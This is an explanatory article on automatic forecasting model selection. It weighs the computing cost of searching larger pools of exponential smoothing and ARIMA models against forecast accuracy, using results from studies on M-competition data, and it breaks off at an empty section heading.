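# How many forecasting models to search: computing effort against forecast accuracy

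## How a forecasting model is chosen from a pool of candidates

In automatic forecasting, software picks a statistical model for a time series, estimates its parameters and projects the series forward, without an analyst looking at the data first. Businesses use it because they have many more series than forecasters. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe firms with more than a thousand product lines, each needing a new forecast at least once a month. At that scale, the software usually tries a range of models on each series and keeps one.

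Suppose a shop has five years of monthly sales for one product (60 numbers) and wants to forecast the next 12. A forecasting program fits each candidate model in turn, finding the parameter values that make the model track the 60 numbers most closely, and records a score. It then forecasts the coming year with the model that has the best score. Commercial planning software works this way now. The routine in Infor's *Auto ETS*, for example, evaluates whichever of its 18 possible models are valid for the series and keeps the one with the lowest AIC, a criterion that balances closeness of fit against complexity.

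The *candidate pool* is the set of models considered for a series. A program that fits and scores every model in the pool carries out an *exhaustive search*, and the number it uses to rank them is the *selection score*. The shop wants *out-of-sample accuracy*, meaning accuracy on data that the program used neither to fit the model nor to select it. The shop can't measure this when it chooses a model, because next year's sales haven't happened yet, so it uses the selection score as a substitute.

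### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Exponential smoothing starts from the idea that recent observations deserve more weight than old ones. In its simplest form the model tracks a single quantity, the level $\ell_t$, and revises it every month:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the month's sales and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the "error correction" form in *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a page of OTexts' online textbook. The old level was the forecast, and the new level is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from that forecast to the actual sales. If $\alpha = 0.3$, an old level of 200 and sales of 240 give a new level of 212. The latest month then has a weight of 0.3 in the level, the month before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on.

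The full family is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonal, and each model in it combines one setting for each of the three. The trend has five settings: none, additive (so many units a month), multiplicative (so many per cent a month, which compounds), and a damped version of each of these two trends, in which growth fades the further ahead the forecast goes. Infor fixes its damping parameter at 0.98, so a slope of five units a month adds about 53 units after a year, where an undamped trend would add 60. Seasonality is absent, additive (December sells 80 units more) or multiplicative (December sells 40% more). The error is additive if the typical miss stays the same size at any level of sales, and multiplicative if it grows with sales. At the same parameter values, the error setting does not affect the point forecasts, but it does change the prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain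 future sales with a stated probability.

Combining two types of error, five types of trend and three seasonal patterns gives 30 models, but 11 of them can run into a division by zero. Nine of these have additive errors with a multiplicative trend or seasonal pattern, and the other two combine multiplicative errors and trends with additive seasonality. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022), which compared pools of different sizes on 50,045 monthly series, used the remaining 19 as the full applicable pool. Eight of those 19 are for data without seasonality. If a series contains zeros or negative values, as sales data does if a product goes one month without a sale, multiplicative errors become unstable and only the six fully additive models apply.

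Most users also get a slightly different pool from these 19 models. The *forecast* package for the statistical language R, by Hyndman and Khandakar, leaves out models with multiplicative trends by default, which reduces the pool to 15. Infor leaves them out too, but its pool has 18 models because it keeps the three that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality.

ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) resemble a regression in which the predictors come from the series' own past. Three whole numbers, written $(p,d,q)$, describe a non-seasonal one. The number $d$ is how many times the program replaces the series by its month-to-month changes, which it does until the result has no drifting level. The number $p$ counts how many past values of that differenced series go into the forecast, and $q$ counts how many past forecast errors do. For ARIMA(1,1,1), writing $z_t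 = y_t - y_{t-1}$ for the change, the model is

$$z_t = c + \phi z_{t-1} + \theta e_{t-1} + e_t$$

with $c$ a constant, $e_t$ this month's error, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ the coefficients to estimate.

Seasonal models have three more numbers, $(P,D,Q)$, for the same operations at lags of whole years. For monthly data, $D$ is the number of times the value from the same month last year is subtracted, $P$ is the number of past values used from 12, 24 or more months back, and $Q$ is the number of past errors used from those lags. So ARIMA(0,1,2)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ predicts the monthly change in the year-on-year difference from the last two errors and that change's value twelve months earlier.

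There are only 30 models in the ETS list, but ARIMA orders have no upper limit, so an exhaustive search of ARIMA models needs a ceiling. Petropoulos and colleagues capped the sum $p+q+P+Q$ at a *maximum order* $K$. The usual alternative to an exhaustive search is a stepwise one, which tries only close neighbours of the best model so far. Although the ARIMA family is larger, it does not contain all of ETS, and Hyndman and Khandakar call the belief that it does a "widespread myth". The linear exponential smoothing models are special cases of ARIMA, but the non-linear ones have no ARIMA counterpart, and many ARIMA models have no ETS counterpart.

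### Scoring candidates on the data that fitted them

Selection scores come in two kinds. The cheaper kind uses the same 60 observations for fitting and for scoring. Its raw material is the likelihood $L$, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. Ranking by likelihood alone would be a poor idea, because an extra parameter nearly always raises it, whether or not the parameter captures anything that will persist. An *information criterion* therefore adds a penalty for the number of parameters $k$. The common ones, with $n$ the number of observations and lower values better, are

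$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = \text{AIC} + k\,(\log n - 2)$$

AIC is Akaike's information criterion, AICc is its correction for small samples, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds $\log n$, which is about 4.1 with 60 observations.

Suppose that two candidates for the shop's series come out as follows.

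| Model | $k$ | $-2\log L$ | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 400 | 406 | 406.43 | 412.28 |
| B | 7 | 391 | 405 | 407.15 | 419.66 |

Model B fits better than model A but has four more parameters. B's AIC is one point better than A's, but its AICc is 0.72 worse and its BIC is much worse. Infor's routine ranks by AIC only, which its documentation lists as a known limitation, and would forecast with B. The exponential smoothing function in R ranks by AICc by default and would forecast with A. The shop would therefore get different forecasts from the same data and the same pool of candidates.

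The small-sample correction shrinks as the number of observations grows. If the same two likelihoods came from 600 observations, B would win on AICc as well. But five years of monthly data is a small sample for this purpose, more so than the example suggests, because Hyndman and Khandakar count a model's starting values as parameters along with its smoothing weights. An additive model with trend and monthly seasonality has 16 parameters (three weights, a starting level, a starting slope and 11 free seasonal values). With $n=60$, the AICc correction alone adds 12.7 points for this model, compared with 0.2 for simple exponential smoothing.

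Information criteria can rank only models whose likelihoods refer to the same data, which matters for any mixed pool. Differencing changes the data, so the R routine for ARIMA first chooses $d$ and $D$ with statistical tests and uses the criterion only for the other orders. The AIC of an ETS model also cannot be compared with that of an ARIMA model. In an example on quarterly cement production, OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS* instead compares the two models' forecasts over a test set.

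### Scoring candidates on data held back

The other kind of score measures a model's errors on data it was not fitted to. The program hides the end of the series, called the *hold-out sample*, fits each candidate to the rest, and compares its forecasts with the hidden values. Forecasters typically make the hold-out sample as long as the period they want to forecast. For our shop, the program would fit each candidate to the first 48 months and score it on the last 12.

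With a single hold-out, a poor model can score best by luck if those 12 months contain a freak order or a sudden shift in level. *Rolling-origin validation* repeats the test from several starting points. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, illustrates it with a series of 25 observations. The program first fits the model to observations 1 to 15 and forecasts the next three. It then adds observation 16, refits, forecasts the next three, and continues through observation 22. These eight origins give 24 errors, compared with three from a single hold-out. Someone short of data can start at observation 17 and shorten the last forecasts, which gives the first fit two more observations but leaves 21 errors.

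With 15 candidates and eight forecast origins, the program runs 120 fits and then refits the winner to the whole series. Choosing by an information criterion takes 15 fits.

Information criteria use all the data, and Petropoulos and colleagues point out that AIC and AICc have a theoretical link to forecasting, because in large samples they pick the model with the smallest squared error one step ahead. BIC has no such link. The shop wants forecasts twelve steps ahead, though, and a hold-out can test models at exactly that horizon. It can also compare models from different families. However, Hyndman and Khandakar argue that a hold-out often supplies too few errors to compare models reliably. It also can't distinguish models with additive errors from those with multiplicative errors when their point forecasts are identical.

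On real series, the choice of criterion affects accuracy less than the disagreement in the table above might suggest. *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria*, by Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos, uses the series of the M3 competition, a large public forecasting contest. On its 1,428 monthly series, AIC and BIC picked the same exponential smoothing model 57.1% of the time and the same ARIMA model only 38.7% of the time. Yet the average monthly errors were 14.38% after selection by AIC, 14.29% by BIC and 14.79% by validation. On yearly series, validation and BIC had nearly equal errors (17.85% and 17.86%), while AIC had the highest at 18.86%. Presumably the criteria mostly disagree about models that produce similar forecasts.

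An average over a thousand series can hide large differences on single series. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023), which compares exponential smoothing models on data from the M4 competition, finds that selection scores disagree significantly and warns that accuracy may suffer when a score favours models that are too simple or too complex. Surprisingly, in-sample error with no penalty for complexity selected models effectively, especially when computed on the most recent observations. Whichever score is used, the selected model's score tends to overstate its accuracy, a bias known as *optimism*.

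### Measuring the forecast afterwards

To find out whether a selection procedure works, researchers need data that it never touched. Petropoulos and colleagues withheld the last 18 months of every series, selected by AICc on the earlier months, and only then compared the forecasts with what had happened. Their measure for point forecasts was the mean absolute scaled error:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}|y_{n+j} - f_{n+j}|}{\frac{1}{n-s}\sum_{t=1}^{n-s}|y_{t+s} - y_t|}$$

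The numerator is the mean absolute error of the forecasts $f_t$ over the $h$ withheld months. The denominator is the mean absolute error, within the earlier data, of a naive rule that repeats the value from the same month a year before ($s = 12$). If the naive rule's error is 50 units and the forecasts' error is 45, MASE is 0.9. This division puts products that sell ten and ten thousand units a month on the same scale, so their errors can be averaged. A value above 1 doesn't prove that the naive rule would have done better over the withheld months, because the numerator and denominator cover different periods.

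Prediction intervals need their own measure, since an interval can be useless by being too wide as well as by missing. For an interval from $l_t$ to $u_t$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ (a different $\alpha$ from the smoothing weight), the interval score is

$$W_t = (u_t - l_t) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l_t - y_t,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y_t - u_t,\,0)$$

The mean scaled interval score, MSIS, is the average of $W_t$ over the forecast months divided by the same denominator as in MASE. As with MASE, lower is better. For a 95% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 40, so each unit by which sales fall outside the interval adds 40 to $W_t$. Suppose the interval runs from 300 to 500. Sales of 450 give a $W_t$ of 200, while sales of 510, ten units outside, give 600. Dividing by the naive error of 50 turns these into 4 and 12.

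### One model for each series, or one for all

With 5,000 products, the shop could run its selection 5,000 times and choose the best model for each product, which is *individual selection*. Or it could find the model with the best average score over all the products and use it for every one, which is *aggregate selection*. Svetunkov's demonstration includes a small example of aggregate selection. Over three simulated series, the errors of ARIMA(0,1,1) averaged about 80% of those of ARIMA(1,1,0), so aggregate selection would use ARIMA(0,1,1) for all three, even if ARIMA(1,1,0) had done better on one of them.

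Because series differ, choosing a model separately for each one (individual selection) would improve accuracy considerably if the selector were perfect. Barrow and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the possible improvement at up to 20–30% in some cases. Real selectors are far from perfect. *Aggregate selection, individual selection, and cluster selection* points to the M4 competition, in which automatic selection within the ETS family did worse than applying damped exponential smoothing to every series, even though the damped model was one of the candidates. The suggested explanation is overfitting, in which a selector working from one short series fits noise rather than structure. The same paper also cites contrary evidence from Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos, who found that individual selection works well within groups of similar series, such as trended or seasonal ones, and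 where the models' relative performance stays stable over time. A compromise is to sort the series into clusters and choose one model per cluster, which showed some potential to beat a single model for all on 645 yearly series from M3.

Aggregate selection in effect gives each series a pool of one model, while individual selection leaves open how many models to try. A larger pool is more likely to contain a model that suits the series, but it requires more *search effort*, the computing used for fitting and scoring, and gives the selector more chances to choose badly. Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing, with at most 30 models, beat the much larger ARIMA family on the seasonal M3 data, while ARIMA did better on the annual data. Hyndman had speculated in 2001 that the size of the ARIMA family put it at a disadvantage by adding uncertainty about which model to use. If he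 was right, a longer search could produce a worse forecast.

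## How the number of candidates drives computing time

The search effort of an automatic forecasting system is the product of five numbers:

$$\text{effort} = \text{series} \times \text{candidates} \times \text{fits per candidate} \times \text{time per fit} \times \text{updates}$$

Take a retailer with a million series, one for each product in each store, that makes new forecasts every month. Its software fits the 15 exponential smoothing models of R's default pool and ranks them by AICc, so each candidate needs one fit. Suppose a fit takes 0.05 seconds, close to the average that Petropoulos and colleagues recorded for this pool on a desktop computer. Over a year the effort is

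$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 15 \times 1 \times 0.05\ \text{s} \times 12 = 9{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}$$

which is 2,500 processor-hours, where one processor-hour is one processor core working for an hour.

The retailer can split the work among many cores because its series don't depend on each other. With 100 cores taking 10,000 series each, a monthly run that would take one core almost nine days finishes in about two hours. The run still uses 208 processor-hours, so a cloud provider that charges for processor time would bill the same amount.

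Halving any of the five numbers halves the total computing time. In practice the numbers change together, because a larger pool usually includes more complicated models, which take longer to fit.

### Counting the candidates

The size of an ARIMA pool is the number of ways to choose four whole numbers $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$, none of them negative, whose sum is at most $K$. To count them, imagine putting $K$ identical balls into five boxes, one for each order and a fifth for whatever part of the allowance goes unused. Four dividers separate the boxes, so every choice corresponds to a row of $K+4$ objects, four of which are dividers. The number of such rows is

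$$\binom{K+4}{4} = \frac{(K+4)(K+3)(K+2)(K+1)}{24}$$

| Maximum order $K$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 | 126 | 210 | 330 | 495 |

Going from $K=7$ to $K=8$ adds 165 candidates, more than the whole pool at $K=5$. The growth comes largely from the seasonal orders. For a series without seasonality, only $p$ and $q$ vary, so there are 45 candidates at $K=8$. The number of fits can be up to twice that in the table, because Petropoulos and colleagues fitted each combination of orders both with and without a constant whenever $d+D$ was at most 1.

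Pools of regression models grow faster still. If a forecaster has $m$ possible predictors, such as price, promotions, holidays and temperature, each can be in or out of the model, which gives $2^m$ subsets. Ten predictors give 1,024 candidates, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Even at a thousandth of a second per fit, an exhaustive search for one series takes 17 minutes with 20 predictors and 12 days with 30.

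Machine-learning methods have settings that the user must fix before training, and a *grid search* tries every combination of the values listed for each setting. Petropoulos and colleagues did this for LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They tried four learning rates, four numbers of trees, three limits on the leaves in a tree and five minimum numbers of observations per leaf. That makes $4\times4\times3\times5 = 240$ candidates, and a fifth setting with four values would have made it 960.

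Those 240 candidates covered all 50,045 series because the LightGBM model was a *global model*, meaning one model trained on many series together. For a global model, the first factor in the equation is 1 instead of 50,045, but each fit is much larger. This model had about 8.8 million training samples.

Tuning can take far longer than making the forecasts. Nicolas Vandeput organised the VN1 competition to forecast sales of about 15,000 products, and published the leading entrants' self-reported computing times in Foresight (2025). Most entrants could train their final models and produce forecasts within 10 minutes. The third-placed entrant spent 3,000 minutes (50 hours) on tuning, and the ninth-placed entrant spent 10,800 minutes (180 hours). The winners reported no tuning time, but their forecasts took 262 minutes to produce because their mix of models included ARIMA.

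### Why some fits take longer than others

For most of these models, no formula gives the best parameter values. The software starts from a guess, runs through the whole series to compute the likelihood, adjusts the values, and repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. A single fit therefore takes many passes through the data, and extra parameters usually mean more passes. R-bloggers' *«smooth» package for R. es() function. Part V. Essential parameters* gives an example using half-hourly electricity demand with a weekly cycle of 336 half-hours. The selected model had 340 parameters, and selecting it took 18.47 seconds, about 25 times as long as our retailer takes for a series.

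According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the seasonal orders $P$ and $Q$ add the most time in ARIMA models, followed by $p$ and $q$. The length of the series matters less. Seasonal models are probably slower because they use older values. ARIMA(2,$d$,0) uses the last two values of the differenced series, while ARIMA(0,$d$,0)(2,$D$,0)$_{12}$ uses values from as far back as 24 months, and the usual way of computing the exact likelihood includes all 24 months in every step. Larger pools contain more of these slow models. Between $K=1$ and $K=8$ the number of candidates grows 99-fold, but the measured time rose from 0.027 to 255 seconds per series, so the average candidate took about 95 times as long. If our retailer ran the $K=8$ search every month at that speed, it would need around 850,000 processor-hours a year.

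In exponential smoothing, simulating prediction intervals takes more computing time than fitting the models. Most of the models have a formula for their intervals, but the four with multiplicative trends don't, so the software simulates many possible futures and calculates the interval from their spread. Petropoulos and colleagues found that this simulation added more time than anything else in the family, including seasonality and trend. Dropping those four models from the pool of 19 cut the average time by 37%, even though only the selected model needed intervals in their timings.

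The LightGBM grid is uneven too, with options of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees. The quarter of the 240 candidates that used 5,000 trees therefore accounted for about three quarters of all the trees grown.

One way to cut the time per fit is to search less thoroughly for the best parameter values. Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos tried this in 2018 with the weight in simple exponential smoothing and found no statistically significant difference in average forecast accuracy between a rougher search and the full one. In a summary of this research for the University of Bath, Petropoulos puts the reduction in computing time at 50–90%, without a comparable loss of accuracy.

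### Validation multiplies the fits

Rolling-origin validation fits every candidate again at each origin. If our retailer used it with eight origins instead of ranking by AICc, its yearly total would go from 2,500 processor-hours to about 20,000. (The true figure would be a little lower, as the early origins have less data to fit.)

Validating at several forecast origins means refitting every candidate at each one, so the added computing time grows with the pool. With eight origins, the 495 ARIMA candidates at $K=8$ require 3,960 fits per series, many of them slow. Petropoulos and colleagues kept validation time to a minimum for their 240 LightGBM candidates by holding back only the last observation of each series. Five origins would have required 1,200 training runs on millions of samples.

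### How often to search again

When a new month of sales comes in, the retailer can repeat the whole search, keep each series' model and re-estimate its parameters, or keep both the model and its parameters unchanged. Many systems repeat the search by default.

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) tested how often to search for a new exponential smoothing model when fitting one series at a time, using monthly series from the M4 competition and daily Walmart sales from the M5. On the monthly data they made three-month forecasts from 36 successive origins, each time using the latest 36 observations, and searched for a new model at intervals of one to 12 months. Between searches they updated the smoothing weights, the starting values, both or neither. According to Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, they found that searching less often than every month gave similar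 or better accuracy and cut computing time substantially. The forecasts also changed less from one month to the next.

Katz then ran a closely related experiment on 47,982 of the M4 monthly series, with the same window, number of origins and horizon. The pool had 12 exponential smoothing models for series with only positive values and six for the rest, and the software chose among them using AICc. Between searches, it kept the chosen model and refitted its parameters every month.

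| Schedule | Searches per series | Computing time | Change in MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every month | 36 | 100% | – |
| Search every 4 months | 9 | 28.2% | 0.00% |
| Search every 8 months | 5 | 16.7% | +0.06% |
| Search every 12 months | 3 | 11.4% | +0.22% |
| Search once, then only refit | 1 | 6.0% | +0.87% |

Katz had decided in advance to treat differences under half a per cent as immaterial, and the losses from every schedule from two to 12 months were below that. On a sample of 4,000 longer series, searching only once led to larger losses, between 1.3% and 1.9%, but they did not clearly grow as the horizon lengthened from three months to 18. Katz's explanation is that switching between exponential smoothing models has little average effect on these series.

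That may not hold when the behaviour of the series changes. In Katz's simulations, searching every month worked better after a sudden, lasting shift. Searching rarely worked better with outliers and temporary bursts, because a new search would react to a disturbance that was about to disappear.

Katz tested searching when a model seemed to have gone wrong. Every six months, the trigger refitted the current model and all its rivals without the latest year of data, then compared their errors on that year. A clear win for a rival led to a change of model, and no model could go more than eight months without a new search. At the three-month horizon, even the best version with this limit did worse than searching every six months. It used 28.3% of the full computing time and raised the error by 0.22%, while searching every six months used 19.9% and raised the error by 0.04%. This is partly because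 the check itself involves fitting the whole pool of models.

The tracking signal is an old check that needs less computing, only a few arithmetic operations a month. It divides the smoothed forecast error by the smoothed absolute error, so it approaches 1 or −1 when forecasts keep missing in the same direction. But it triggered about nine searches per series and did no better than a calendar with nine searches. It did better when Katz used it only to decide when to search and chose the model by AICc. It then beat the eight-month calendar at every horizon, though only by 0.0010 in MASE at three months and 0.0017 at 18 months.

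*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared ten global methods. Five were neural networks, and the others were linear regression and tree-based methods such as LightGBM. Zanotti used 28,298 daily Walmart series and the 15,053 weekly series of the VN1 competition, holding back a year for testing. Retraining intervals ranged from one week to the whole year. Each method's settings stayed fixed, so an update means training the model again without searching for new settings.

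Retraining every two weeks instead of every week almost halved the computing time. Retraining monthly often cut it by 75%, and never retraining cut it by about 90%, although on the daily data the reduction for neural networks levelled off at around 50%. Point forecast errors hardly changed on the Walmart data and even fell on the VN1 data. Where accuracy got worse, the loss was under 5% even with no retraining, except for CatBoost, a tree-based method. Forecasts of the whole range of outcomes were more sensitive to less frequent retraining. On the Walmart data they got steadily worse as the retraining interval grew, by up to 5–6%, but the differences weren't statistically significant for intervals of up to a month or two. Zanotti notes that demand in both datasets was fairly stable, which makes an old model look better than it would after a large change in the market.

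Other studies found that frequent updates improved accuracy. In *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021), more frequent retraining generally improved all the models. Retraining ARIMA every day halved its percentage error, while random forests and a neural network improved less. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) reports that an add-on for large pretrained forecasting models generally did better the more often it was refitted. The add-on is a linear model whose best parameters come from a formula, so refitting it takes little computation.

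These results conflict less with Katz's than they appear to, because the updates re-estimate a model that the forecaster has already chosen. Katz's schedules also include this step every month, and it takes little computing time. Judging by the times in the table, refitting one model took about a thirtieth as long as a search. That is less than the twelfth one would expect from a pool of 12, presumably because the selected models tend to be simpler than the average candidate. If our retailer searched every four months and refitted its model in each of the other months, it would keep its parameters current and cut its yearly total from 2,500 processor-hours to 750.

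## What larger pools did to accuracy in exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Our retailer could also save computing time by fitting fewer models to each series. In a 2025 study in the *Journal of the Operational Research Society*, Petropoulos and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy. They forecast 50,045 monthly series with 13 pools of candidate models, five of exponential smoothing and eight of ARIMA, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

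The series come from three forecasting competitions: 617 from the original M competition, 1,428 from M3 and 48,000 (96% of the total) from M4. Their average history is about 210 months, judging by the number of training samples the researchers cut from them for LightGBM. For each series and pool, the software selected a model by AICc and forecast the 18 withheld months once. Selecting by AIC or BIC led to very similar conclusions. The timings include fitting the whole pool and computing the selected model's prediction intervals, with each series run on a single core.

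### Five pools of exponential smoothing models

The largest pool held the 19 applicable models. Petropoulos and colleagues removed three overlapping groups of models from it, first one group at a time and then all three together.

- Four models have multiplicative trends, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Without them, 15 models remain.
- Seven models have a trend without damping, and earlier studies had found that undamped linear trends tend to forecast too high. Without them, 12 remain, including two with damped multiplicative trends.
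- Three models combine multiplicative errors with additive seasonality, which tends to produce very wide prediction intervals. Without them, 16 remain.

Removing all three groups leaves eight models: two with only a level, two with a trend, two with seasonality and two with both. Each pair has one model with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. Every trend is additive and damped, and the type of seasonality matches the type of error.

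| Pool | Models | MASE | MSIS | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicable models | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.937 | 1.268 |
| No mismatched error and seasonality | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.942 | 1.023 |
| No multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 8.258 | 0.797 |
| No undamped trends | 12 | 0.979 | 14.922 | 0.898 |
| All three groups removed | 8 | 0.942 | 8.201 | 0.365 |

The 8-model pool was the fastest and had the lowest point forecast error and the best interval score. Compared with the 19-model pool, it cut the error by 10% and the computing time by 71%. The 12-model pool was slower than the 15-model pool because it still contained models whose intervals require simulation.

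Petropoulos and colleagues also ran Diebold–Mariano tests at each forecast horizon to assess whether the average difference between two sets of forecast errors could be due to chance. The 8-model pool was significantly better than its rivals at 50% to 100% of the horizons for point forecasts and at 28% to 67% for prediction intervals, depending on the rival. It was never significantly worse. With 50,045 series, though, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

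The software also selected trend models less often from the smaller pool, for 51% of series instead of 58%. About a fifth of the series that had received a model with a trend but no seasonality now received one with only a level. Fourteen of the 19 models have a trend, compared with four of the eight, and having more trend models gives the software more chances to find one that happens to fit.

### The effect of multiplicative trends

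The average MSIS of 2,375 is too far above the 15-model pool's 8.3 to be typical of most series. On a few series, the forecasts and intervals became extremely large, and those series dominated the averages. Fifty such series would be enough to raise the average MASE from 0.947 to 1.046, if each had a MASE of about 100 and the other 49,995 series had the same errors as with the 15-model pool.

To see how a forecast explodes, suppose sales are 100 and have just risen by 20. An additive trend of 20 units a month and a multiplicative trend of 20% a month both forecast 120 for next month. After 18 months, the additive trend reaches 460 and the multiplicative one 2,662. AICc depends on how well each model predicted past sales one month ahead, where the two kinds of trend can look nearly the same, so it offers little protection against a model that goes badly wrong at 18 months.

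Damping helps, but how much depends on the damping parameter. R Documentation's *Exponential smoothing state space model* gives limits of 0.8 and 0.98 for it. A damped multiplicative trend that starts at 20% a month would take sales from 100 to about 205 after 18 months at the lower limit, but to about 1,520 at the upper one. This fits the results for the 12-model pool, which kept the damped multiplicative trends and scored far better than the 19-model pool but worse than the 15-model pool.

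Most users never run the 19-model search, because R's default pool has left out multiplicative trends since May 2015. With the default settings, the relevant comparison is between 15 models and eight. Moving to the smaller pool lowers MASE from 0.947 to 0.942, or about 0.5%, improves the interval score by 0.7%, and cuts computing time by 54%. From this experiment, our retailer has good reason to expect the eight-model pool to produce forecasts faster without losing accuracy, but little reason to expect noticeably better forecasts.

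### Checking 337,365 other pools

Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of eight models could look arbitrary. They therefore calculated the accuracy of every possible pool containing at least one model of each kind: level only, trend only, seasonal only, and trend with seasonality. The 19 models include two, six, three and eight of these. A group of $m$ models has $2^m-1$ subsets that aren't empty, so the number of pools is

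$$(2^2-1)(2^6-1)(2^3-1)(2^8-1) = 3\times63\times7\times255 = 337{,}365$$

The software has to fit the 19 models to each series only once. It can then find the model with the lowest AICc in any pool without refitting.

The 8-model pool ranked in the top 1%, so at most 3,373 pools did better. It also did well among pools of its own size. Its good result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of how the five original pools were drawn up.

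But the ranking is less impressive given the effect of multiplicative trends. Without the four models that have them, the groups shrink to two, four, three and six, which gives $3\times15\times7\times63 = 19{,}845$ pools, or one in 17 of the total. The other 94% contain at least one multiplicative-trend model, and these models made the averages in the table much worse. If the 3,373 best pools all came from the 19,845 without such models, a place in the top 1% overall would guarantee only a place in the top 17% of that group.

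Multiplicative trends also complicate any comparison between small and large pools. Half of the 288 possible pools with four models have no multiplicative trends, as do 11% of the 40,172 pools with eight models. Every pool with more than 15 models has at least one. A small pool may therefore do better simply because it is more likely to leave out the models whose forecasts explode.

The researchers also chose their eight models knowing from decades of research that damped trends are hard to beat. Some of that evidence, including the M4 result described in section 1, came from the same data as the experiment. The experiment shows that experts can safely remove more than half of a well-studied pool, but not that our retailer could remove 11 models at random or would know which to remove from a less familiar family.

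### Eight pools of ARIMA models

For ARIMA, Petropoulos and colleagues varied the size of the pool by raising the maximum order $K$ from 1 to 8 and searching every combination of orders each time, so they didn't have to pick individual models. In the table below, the time per candidate is the time per series divided by the number of order combinations. The last column is the percentage of series for which the selected orders changed from the previous $K$.

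| $K$ | Candidates | MASE | MSIS | Seconds per series | Seconds per candidate | New orders selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.969 | 0.027 | 0.005 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.727 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 77.4% |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.745 | 0.850 | 0.024 | 64.7% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.762 | 4.281 | 0.061 | 54.7% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.800 | 16.065 | 0.13 | 46.9% |
| 6 | 210 | 0.935 | 8.891 | 48.102 | 0.23 | 41.2% |
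| 7 | 330 | 0.938 | 8.970 | 119.458 | 0.36 | 36.4% |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.111 | 255.347 | 0.52 | 32.3% |

The average time per candidate understates how slow the largest models are. The last step adds 165 candidates and 136 seconds, or 0.82 seconds per new candidate. The time per fit is between half of these figures and the full amount, because the software fitted some combinations twice, with and without a constant. For all 50,045 series, the search takes about 60 processor-hours at $K=4$ and about 3,550 at $K=8$, which would keep all six cores of the researchers' desktop busy for almost 25 days.

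Those 25 days would make the forecasts slightly worse. The error falls until $K=4$ and then rises, but from $K=2$ upwards the best and worst results differ by only 0.010, or about 1%. The searches at $K=2$ and $K=7$ had the same average error, though the search at $K=7$ took 830 times as long.

$K=4$ beat $K=3$ by only 0.002 and $K=5$ by 0.001, and the researchers identified it as the best by comparing all eight pools on the test data, so these results don't show that four is the best setting in general. There is stronger evidence against the smallest and largest pools. Accuracy at $K=1$ was significantly worse than with larger pools. The pools with $K=2$ and $K=4$ were never significantly worse than the others, and they were significantly better than those with $K\ge6$ at 61% to 94% of the horizons.

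Petropoulos and colleagues take the falling percentages in the last column as a sign that a longer search becomes less likely to find a better model. But it still finds a model with a better score surprisingly often. Each pool adds to the previous one only combinations whose orders sum to exactly $K$, so the selected orders change only if one of these new combinations scores best. At $K=8$, almost a third of the series therefore received a model with eight autoregressive and moving-average terms, the most allowed.

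These larger models did not forecast better on average. Moving from $K=7$ to $K=8$ raised the average MASE by 0.003. Only 32.3% of the series received new orders, so the average increase among them was about 0.009, or roughly 1%. By contrast, when $K$ rose from 1 to 2, MASE fell by an average of about 0.031 among the series with new orders. The researchers suggest that information criteria may not penalise overfitting enough. AICc penalises each extra parameter but does not adjust for the number of models compared, which matters because the best score among many is partly due to luck.

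As $K$ increased, prediction intervals began to worsen sooner than point forecasts. Their score was best at $K=2$ and got worse with every further increase. The intervals from every ARIMA pool contained the outcome less often than their stated probabilities, with $K=1$ coming closest. This is probably because a model with more terms follows past data more closely, so its past errors are smaller and the software makes the intervals too narrow.

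In section 1, Hyndman speculated that the size of the ARIMA family puts it at a disadvantage. The right-hand side of the curve supports this, but the loss of accuracy is only about 1%. On these series, every ARIMA pool from $K=2$ upwards had a lower average MASE than the best exponential smoothing pool. The ARIMA search at $K=2$ was also faster than the 8-model exponential smoothing search, taking 0.144 seconds rather than 0.365. However, the ARIMA search's interval score was 6% worse, so a retailer that uses prediction intervals to set safety stock might still prefer exponential smoothing.

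All of these results come from a single forecast origin per series. Averaging over 50,045 series removes much of the luck of using one origin, but less if many series end at about the same time and share an economic shock. When Petropoulos and colleagues used 13 test windows for another part of their study, they called the results "more robust and representative" than those from a single window. The ARIMA curve is so shallow that, with several origins, its minimum could plausibly fall at $K=3$ or $K=5$.

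### A similar test at Google

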